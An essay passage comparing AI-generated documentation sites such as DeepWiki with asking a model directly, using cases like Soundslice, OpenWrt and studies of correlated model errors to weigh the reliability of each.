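Searches also miss important pages. In a February 2025 post on OpenAI's deep research tool, which reads dozens of pages and writes a report, Willison noted that a reader can catch most invented claims by opening the references. Opening them won't show the reader what the search missed.

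A model with access to the code has roughly what DeepWiki's indexer has, plus two advantages. It can read the reader's own copy, which may be a release from last year with a different number in the settings file, whereas the public page describes the repository as it was on the day of indexing. A coding agent can also often run the program. The second premise is strongest here, because a reader with the code, the settings and a capable agent should usually get a better answer about the system's current behaviour than any general page can give. That conclusion is based on the evidence available to the model, not on measured results, and it doesn't extend to intent, since an agent that finds a 72-hour limit in the code still can't tell whether anyone promised it.

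Having access to the files doesn't guarantee that the model uses them. The maintainer of Lofi, the miniature Spotify player, asked DeepWiki's question box about some unusual code that lets people move the window anywhere on the screen. DeepWiki answered that it had no access to those files, although it did. Another programmer tested DeepWiki by asking how to use a nonexistent "pipeline" operator in lodash, a popular JavaScript library. DeepWiki correctly replied that the operator didn't exist and suggested two real functions that do the job. The programmer suspected that the model had seen a lot of lodash code in training, but Lofi's maintainer couldn't count on the same for Lofi's code.

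### One page or a thousand answers

The fourth premise compares one bad page with one bad conversation. But if a thousand people would have read the page, a thousand conversations will take its place, and some of those will go wrong too.

Suppose the page has a 5% chance of being wrong, as does each private answer, and errors in separate conversations are unrelated.

| | 1,000 people read one page | 1,000 people get separate answers |
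|---|---|---|
| Average number misled | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that nobody is misled | 95% | Practically zero |
| Chance that everybody is misled | 5% | Practically zero |
| Typical result | 0 | Between 36 and 64 |

Asking a model directly and reading a published page carry the same expected harm if each misled person does the same amount of damage. But the page concentrates the harm, because all its readers see the same error. That is worse if harm grows faster than the number of people misled, for example if a thousand companies choose the same insecure setting and an attacker has to learn only one trick.

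More importantly, a published page can be corrected. If someone notices a mistake after 200 of the 1,000 readers have seen the page, and the publisher fixes it, the other 800 get the right answer. With prompt corrections like that, the average number misled falls from 50 to 10. No one can fix a thousand private answers this way, because the person who finds a mistake can't reach the other people who received it.

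But if nobody maintains a page, an error on it will remain for every later reader. If the error rate for private answers has meanwhile dropped to 2% because the models improved, asking will mislead 20 of the next thousand people on average, while the old page will still mislead 50. Whether publication helps or hurts therefore depends mostly on whether anyone corrects the page.

The assumption that private errors are unrelated is also doubtful, since many of those thousand people will ask the same model much the same question. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how this affected one company. Soundslice, Holovaty's music service, turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play back and edit. In 2025 its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed in plain text, which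 Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to import this kind of tablature into Soundslice.

According to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*, Soundslice received around 5 to 10 such uploads a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total. That doesn't count people who believed ChatGPT but never uploaded anything. ChatGPT repeated the same error in private conversations, so Soundslice had no page to correct. The company considered adding disclaimers but instead built the missing feature, which made ChatGPT's claim true.

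Steve Yegge turned this into a method for Beads, a command-line tool for AI agents. In a passage that Willison quotes, Yegge describes watching which nonexistent commands the agents tried, and he kept adding them until nearly every guess worked. The method depends on different agents making similar guesses.

An AI's error in a private conversation can also spread beyond it. In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation and the reporter hadn't checked. The error misled the reporter and then an unknown number of readers, and it was corrected publicly only because it had been published.

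### Bugs that OpenWrt's users found on DeepWiki

OpenWrt is a free operating system for home routers, and volunteers maintain many of its add-on packages. In a post on the project's forum, *Important Consideration*, the maintainer of many packages reported that several users had recently got in touch about "bugs" they had found by reading DeepWiki. The packages were working as designed, but DeepWiki had described them wrongly, and the users assumed that any mismatch was the package's fault. Some had become quite frustrated.

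The errors included wrong descriptions of settings and commands, wrong assumptions about how a package works with the rest of OpenWrt, and misleading statements about its dependencies. The post includes neither the number of reports nor the false sentences themselves, so readers can't tell from it how common the problem is. But it does show that a false page wastes the time of its reader and then of a volunteer who had no part in writing it.

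The maintainer also complained that a page can't be removed and doesn't change when the code does, though DeepWiki's makers have taken down at least one author's projects on request, and some pages do get updates. The post also points out that maintainers can correct a page only if they know about it, and that looking up a project DeepWiki hasn't covered yet makes it generate a page, possibly with new errors.

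Still, the users could point to a page, so the maintainer could trace the reports to DeepWiki and warn everyone on the forum at once. Holovaty, by contrast, had to work out the cause from screenshots.

In the post, the maintainer still calls DeepWiki an excellent starting point for readers who check its content against the code or by testing. OpenWrt's official documentation is often minimal, outdated or missing, because volunteers have little time to write it.

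### From a public page into private answers

A user who gives up on DeepWiki and asks a chatbot may still get DeepWiki's answer. If the chatbot searches the web and finds the generated page, it can restate the false default in its own words, perhaps without the "Last indexed" date that would have made a careful reader suspicious. The user then has two matching statements that both come from the same page.

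Something like this already happens with ordinary web pages. A programmer looking up a health question followed a chatbot's citation to a blog post that contained an obvious fabrication and looked like another model had written it. *Encanto 2* shows that the source doesn't have to be AI-written, as long as the search finds it and the model treats it as true.

Generated pages can also spread errors more slowly, through training. Companies train models on text from the web, so a generated page could influence later models' answers about a project even when they don't search. Several programmers worry that each generation of models will pick up the mistakes of the one before and add to them. This is plausible for a small project. If only three web pages describe a package and two of them are generated, a model has little chance of learning which is right. But documented cases of a later model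 reproducing a DeepWiki error from its training are hard to find, and companies do filter their training data.

One suggested remedy is a standard tag in a page's code that marks text as AI-generated, so that search engines and model developers can treat it differently. A sceptic replied that large companies had already ignored websites' requests not to collect their text. The tag would still help publishers keep their own generated pages separate from their sources.

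A simpler check is to ask the chatbot which pages it used and open them. If the only source is an AI-generated site, the answer is no better supported than that site.

### Asking a second model

The third premise recommends comparing models, which works best when they disagree, because at least one must be wrong and the reader knows what to check. Agreement is much harder to interpret because models can share mistakes when they answer questions, just as they can when they grade documentation.

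*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

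Models from the same company matched more often, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The questions may explain part of this. A strong model misses few easy questions, so a larger share of its errors will be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and good models should agree on those. The same problem can affect documentation, because a misleading function name can tempt several models into the same error.

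*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions. The real vote fell far short of that because the models tended to get the same questions wrong.

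Readers usually hope to avoid this by choosing a second model from another company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested the idea with 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged the same true and false claims, and the researchers read its verdicts from its internal activity. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim, because comparing their answers can't reveal that error. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%).

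The reason is in the arithmetic. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected from unrelated errors, and the second is the extra overlap. In the first comparison, switching to another model family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Suppose a reader's first model accepts 20% of false claims.

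| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family but more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Errors completely unrelated | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

In this invented example, a more accurate second model helps more than a more distantly related one. The real pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models can matter a great deal, even though their families hardly matter. Those models were publicly downloadable and judged short statements without access to any documents. Two current models that can both read the code might share fewer errors, or they might both rely on the same outdated comment.

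### Asking the same model again

Readers who have only one model often ask it twice. If it gives the same answer in a new conversation, that feels like confirmation.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. Agreement among the 50 answers predicted accuracy only weakly. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main test, was the most consistent on graduate-level science questions. It gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 on 77% of them, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

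GPT-4.1 is now old, and those questions were very hard for it, so a current model would have a much lower error rate. But the method has a more general weakness. Repetition measures how likely a model is to give an answer, and it can be very likely to give an invented one. The page on caching is an example, because the files give no expiry time. If the model has a 90% chance of answering "60 minutes", ten separate conversations have about a 74% chance of producing that answer at least nine times, even though all ten answers would come from the same habit rather than the files.

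Agreement was a somewhat better guide in Ding's mathematics questions, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than in the science questions, which offered four choices. Wrong answers are less likely to match by accident when there are a thousand possible answers. Expiry times are closer to the science questions. Programmers like round numbers, so in practice a model is choosing among perhaps half a dozen.

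But if the answers vary, for example from 60 minutes to 24 hours to 10 minutes, the reader has learned with little effort that the model can't be relied on for that value.

Asking a model about the opposite claim is a better test than repeating the question. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one in each pair was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reader can see this without knowing which is true. When two models' written verdicts both accepted a false claim, both had also accepted its true counterpart in 30% to 78% of cases. In the rest, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers looked just like correct ones. A reader could ask in one conversation whether links expire within 72 hours of creation, and in another whether they last longer. If the model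 says yes to both, it is guessing, but a yes and a no are only weak evidence that it is right.

Some follow-up questions make the model look at the evidence again. Mike Caulfield, whose work Willison discusses, noticed that Google's AI search usually recognized a well-known piece of misinformation about an old photograph but occasionally repeated it as true. He then asked for the evidence for and against the photograph showing the person in question. The model first called the evidence on both sides compelling, but then correctly concluded that the photograph was a fake. This is only one example, but asking for evidence should work better than asking "Are you sure?", because that question invites the model to change its tone without giving it anything new to read.

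For software, the most useful follow-up is to ask for the file name and the exact lines. A model can invent a quotation, as the *New York Times* found out, but the reader can search the file for the quoted text in a few seconds. The answer fails the check if the text isn't there, and if it is, the reader still has to check whether it supports the claim.

### What only a published page can do

If 1,000 readers each take ten minutes to check an answer, they spend about 167 hours in total. One person can save most of that time by spending two hours checking a published page properly. This is the best argument for publishing, and the arguments for asking a model directly don't weaken it, because they are about pages that nobody has checked.

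A published page is also a stable reference. A bug report can link to it, a new employee can read the same text as everyone else, and two people who disagree about a setting can at least agree on what the documentation says. If the page has a version history, they can see what it said when somebody configured the server. A model's private answer is difficult to use this way because the next person who asks may get a different one.

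That variation also troubles people who write documentation. In Ubuntu Server Gazette's *AI-bots shall eat my docs…*, a technical author for Ubuntu Server, a Linux operating system, explains that AI tools have no equivalent of Google Analytics. Writers who want to know how models represent their work have to draw up long lists of questions and periodically ask every model. Even then, the answers may depend on a user's earlier conversations, so writers can't be sure they are seeing what other users see.

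Another advantage of reading is that newcomers don't need to know what to ask. The file-sharing service's owner may never think to ask a model whether a cancelled link keeps working for a while, but a heading called "Cancelling a link" could prompt the question, even if the text under it is wrong. This applies to generated pages too, which is probably why so many programmers who criticize DeepWiki's details still like it as an overview.

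Most of the other advantages of a published page depend on someone maintaining it. Readers get little of the benefit from a generated page with no reviewer, no history and no way to report an error.

Ubuntu's server documentation team goes further in arguing for human-written pages. The Gazette's author refused to let a model create documentation or make major changes to it, arguing that models need trusted primary sources to work well and that these come from human experts. If the team let a model write the documentation, other models would learn about Ubuntu from that model's output.

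The author adds that models can't create good documentation where none exists. That seems too sweeping, because a model that can read the code can describe much of what a program does and check some of its descriptions by running the program. The claim does hold for intent and support, which the code doesn't contain. Somebody has to write those down before a model can repeat them. People who ask a chatbot whether Ubuntu supports something therefore depend on the official documentation, even if they never open it.

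The team did let models do smaller jobs. Claude wrote short search-engine descriptions for almost 250 pages, which saved an estimated one or two weeks of work. It also helped convert a set of pages to another format. On 2 of the 53 pages it edited, the text no longer matched the live documentation, and the author never found out why. A reader who had asked about one of the other 51 pages would have had no reason to think thorough reviews were needed, but the author concluded that thorough, nitpicky reviews were unavoidable.

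If everyone asks a model in private, this shared supply of checked text may shrink. Stack Overflow reports that 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, while AI tools still draw on the answers people wrote there. One programmer worried that users who rely on generated documentation will stop sending corrections to the real documentation. OpenWrt's documentation is already thin because its volunteers have little time, and handling a bug report that turns out to be about DeepWiki uses up some of it.

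### Choosing between them

Asking a model directly is better for a narrow question about a particular installation, provided the model can read the code and the settings in use. It also suits questions no page would cover, such as why two particular settings conflict. If the model can answer only from memory, and the software is obscure or has changed recently, even an unchecked page that links to the files is probably a better place to start, because the reader can follow the links and check the page against the files.

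A maintained page is better when several people need the same answer, or when they will need it again next year. It is also better for finding out what the maintainers promise, because their documentation is close to the primary source and a model's answer is at best a report of it. If the page doesn't cover support, the reader should ask the maintainers rather than a model.

A generated site and a conversation with a model are about equally useful for getting to know an unfamiliar codebase, and many people will want both. Reading the site's overview helps them decide what to ask, and the model's answers can reveal mistakes in the overview.

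Readers who intend to act on a claim have to check it against the same primary source, whether they asked a model or read a published page. To check the 72-hour limit, the owner of the file-sharing service could open the settings file for version 4.2, or create a link and try it after 73 hours. An agent can find the file and run the test. If the page is wrong and accepts corrections, the owner can report the error with the line number, so that later readers and models that search for the answer find the right one.
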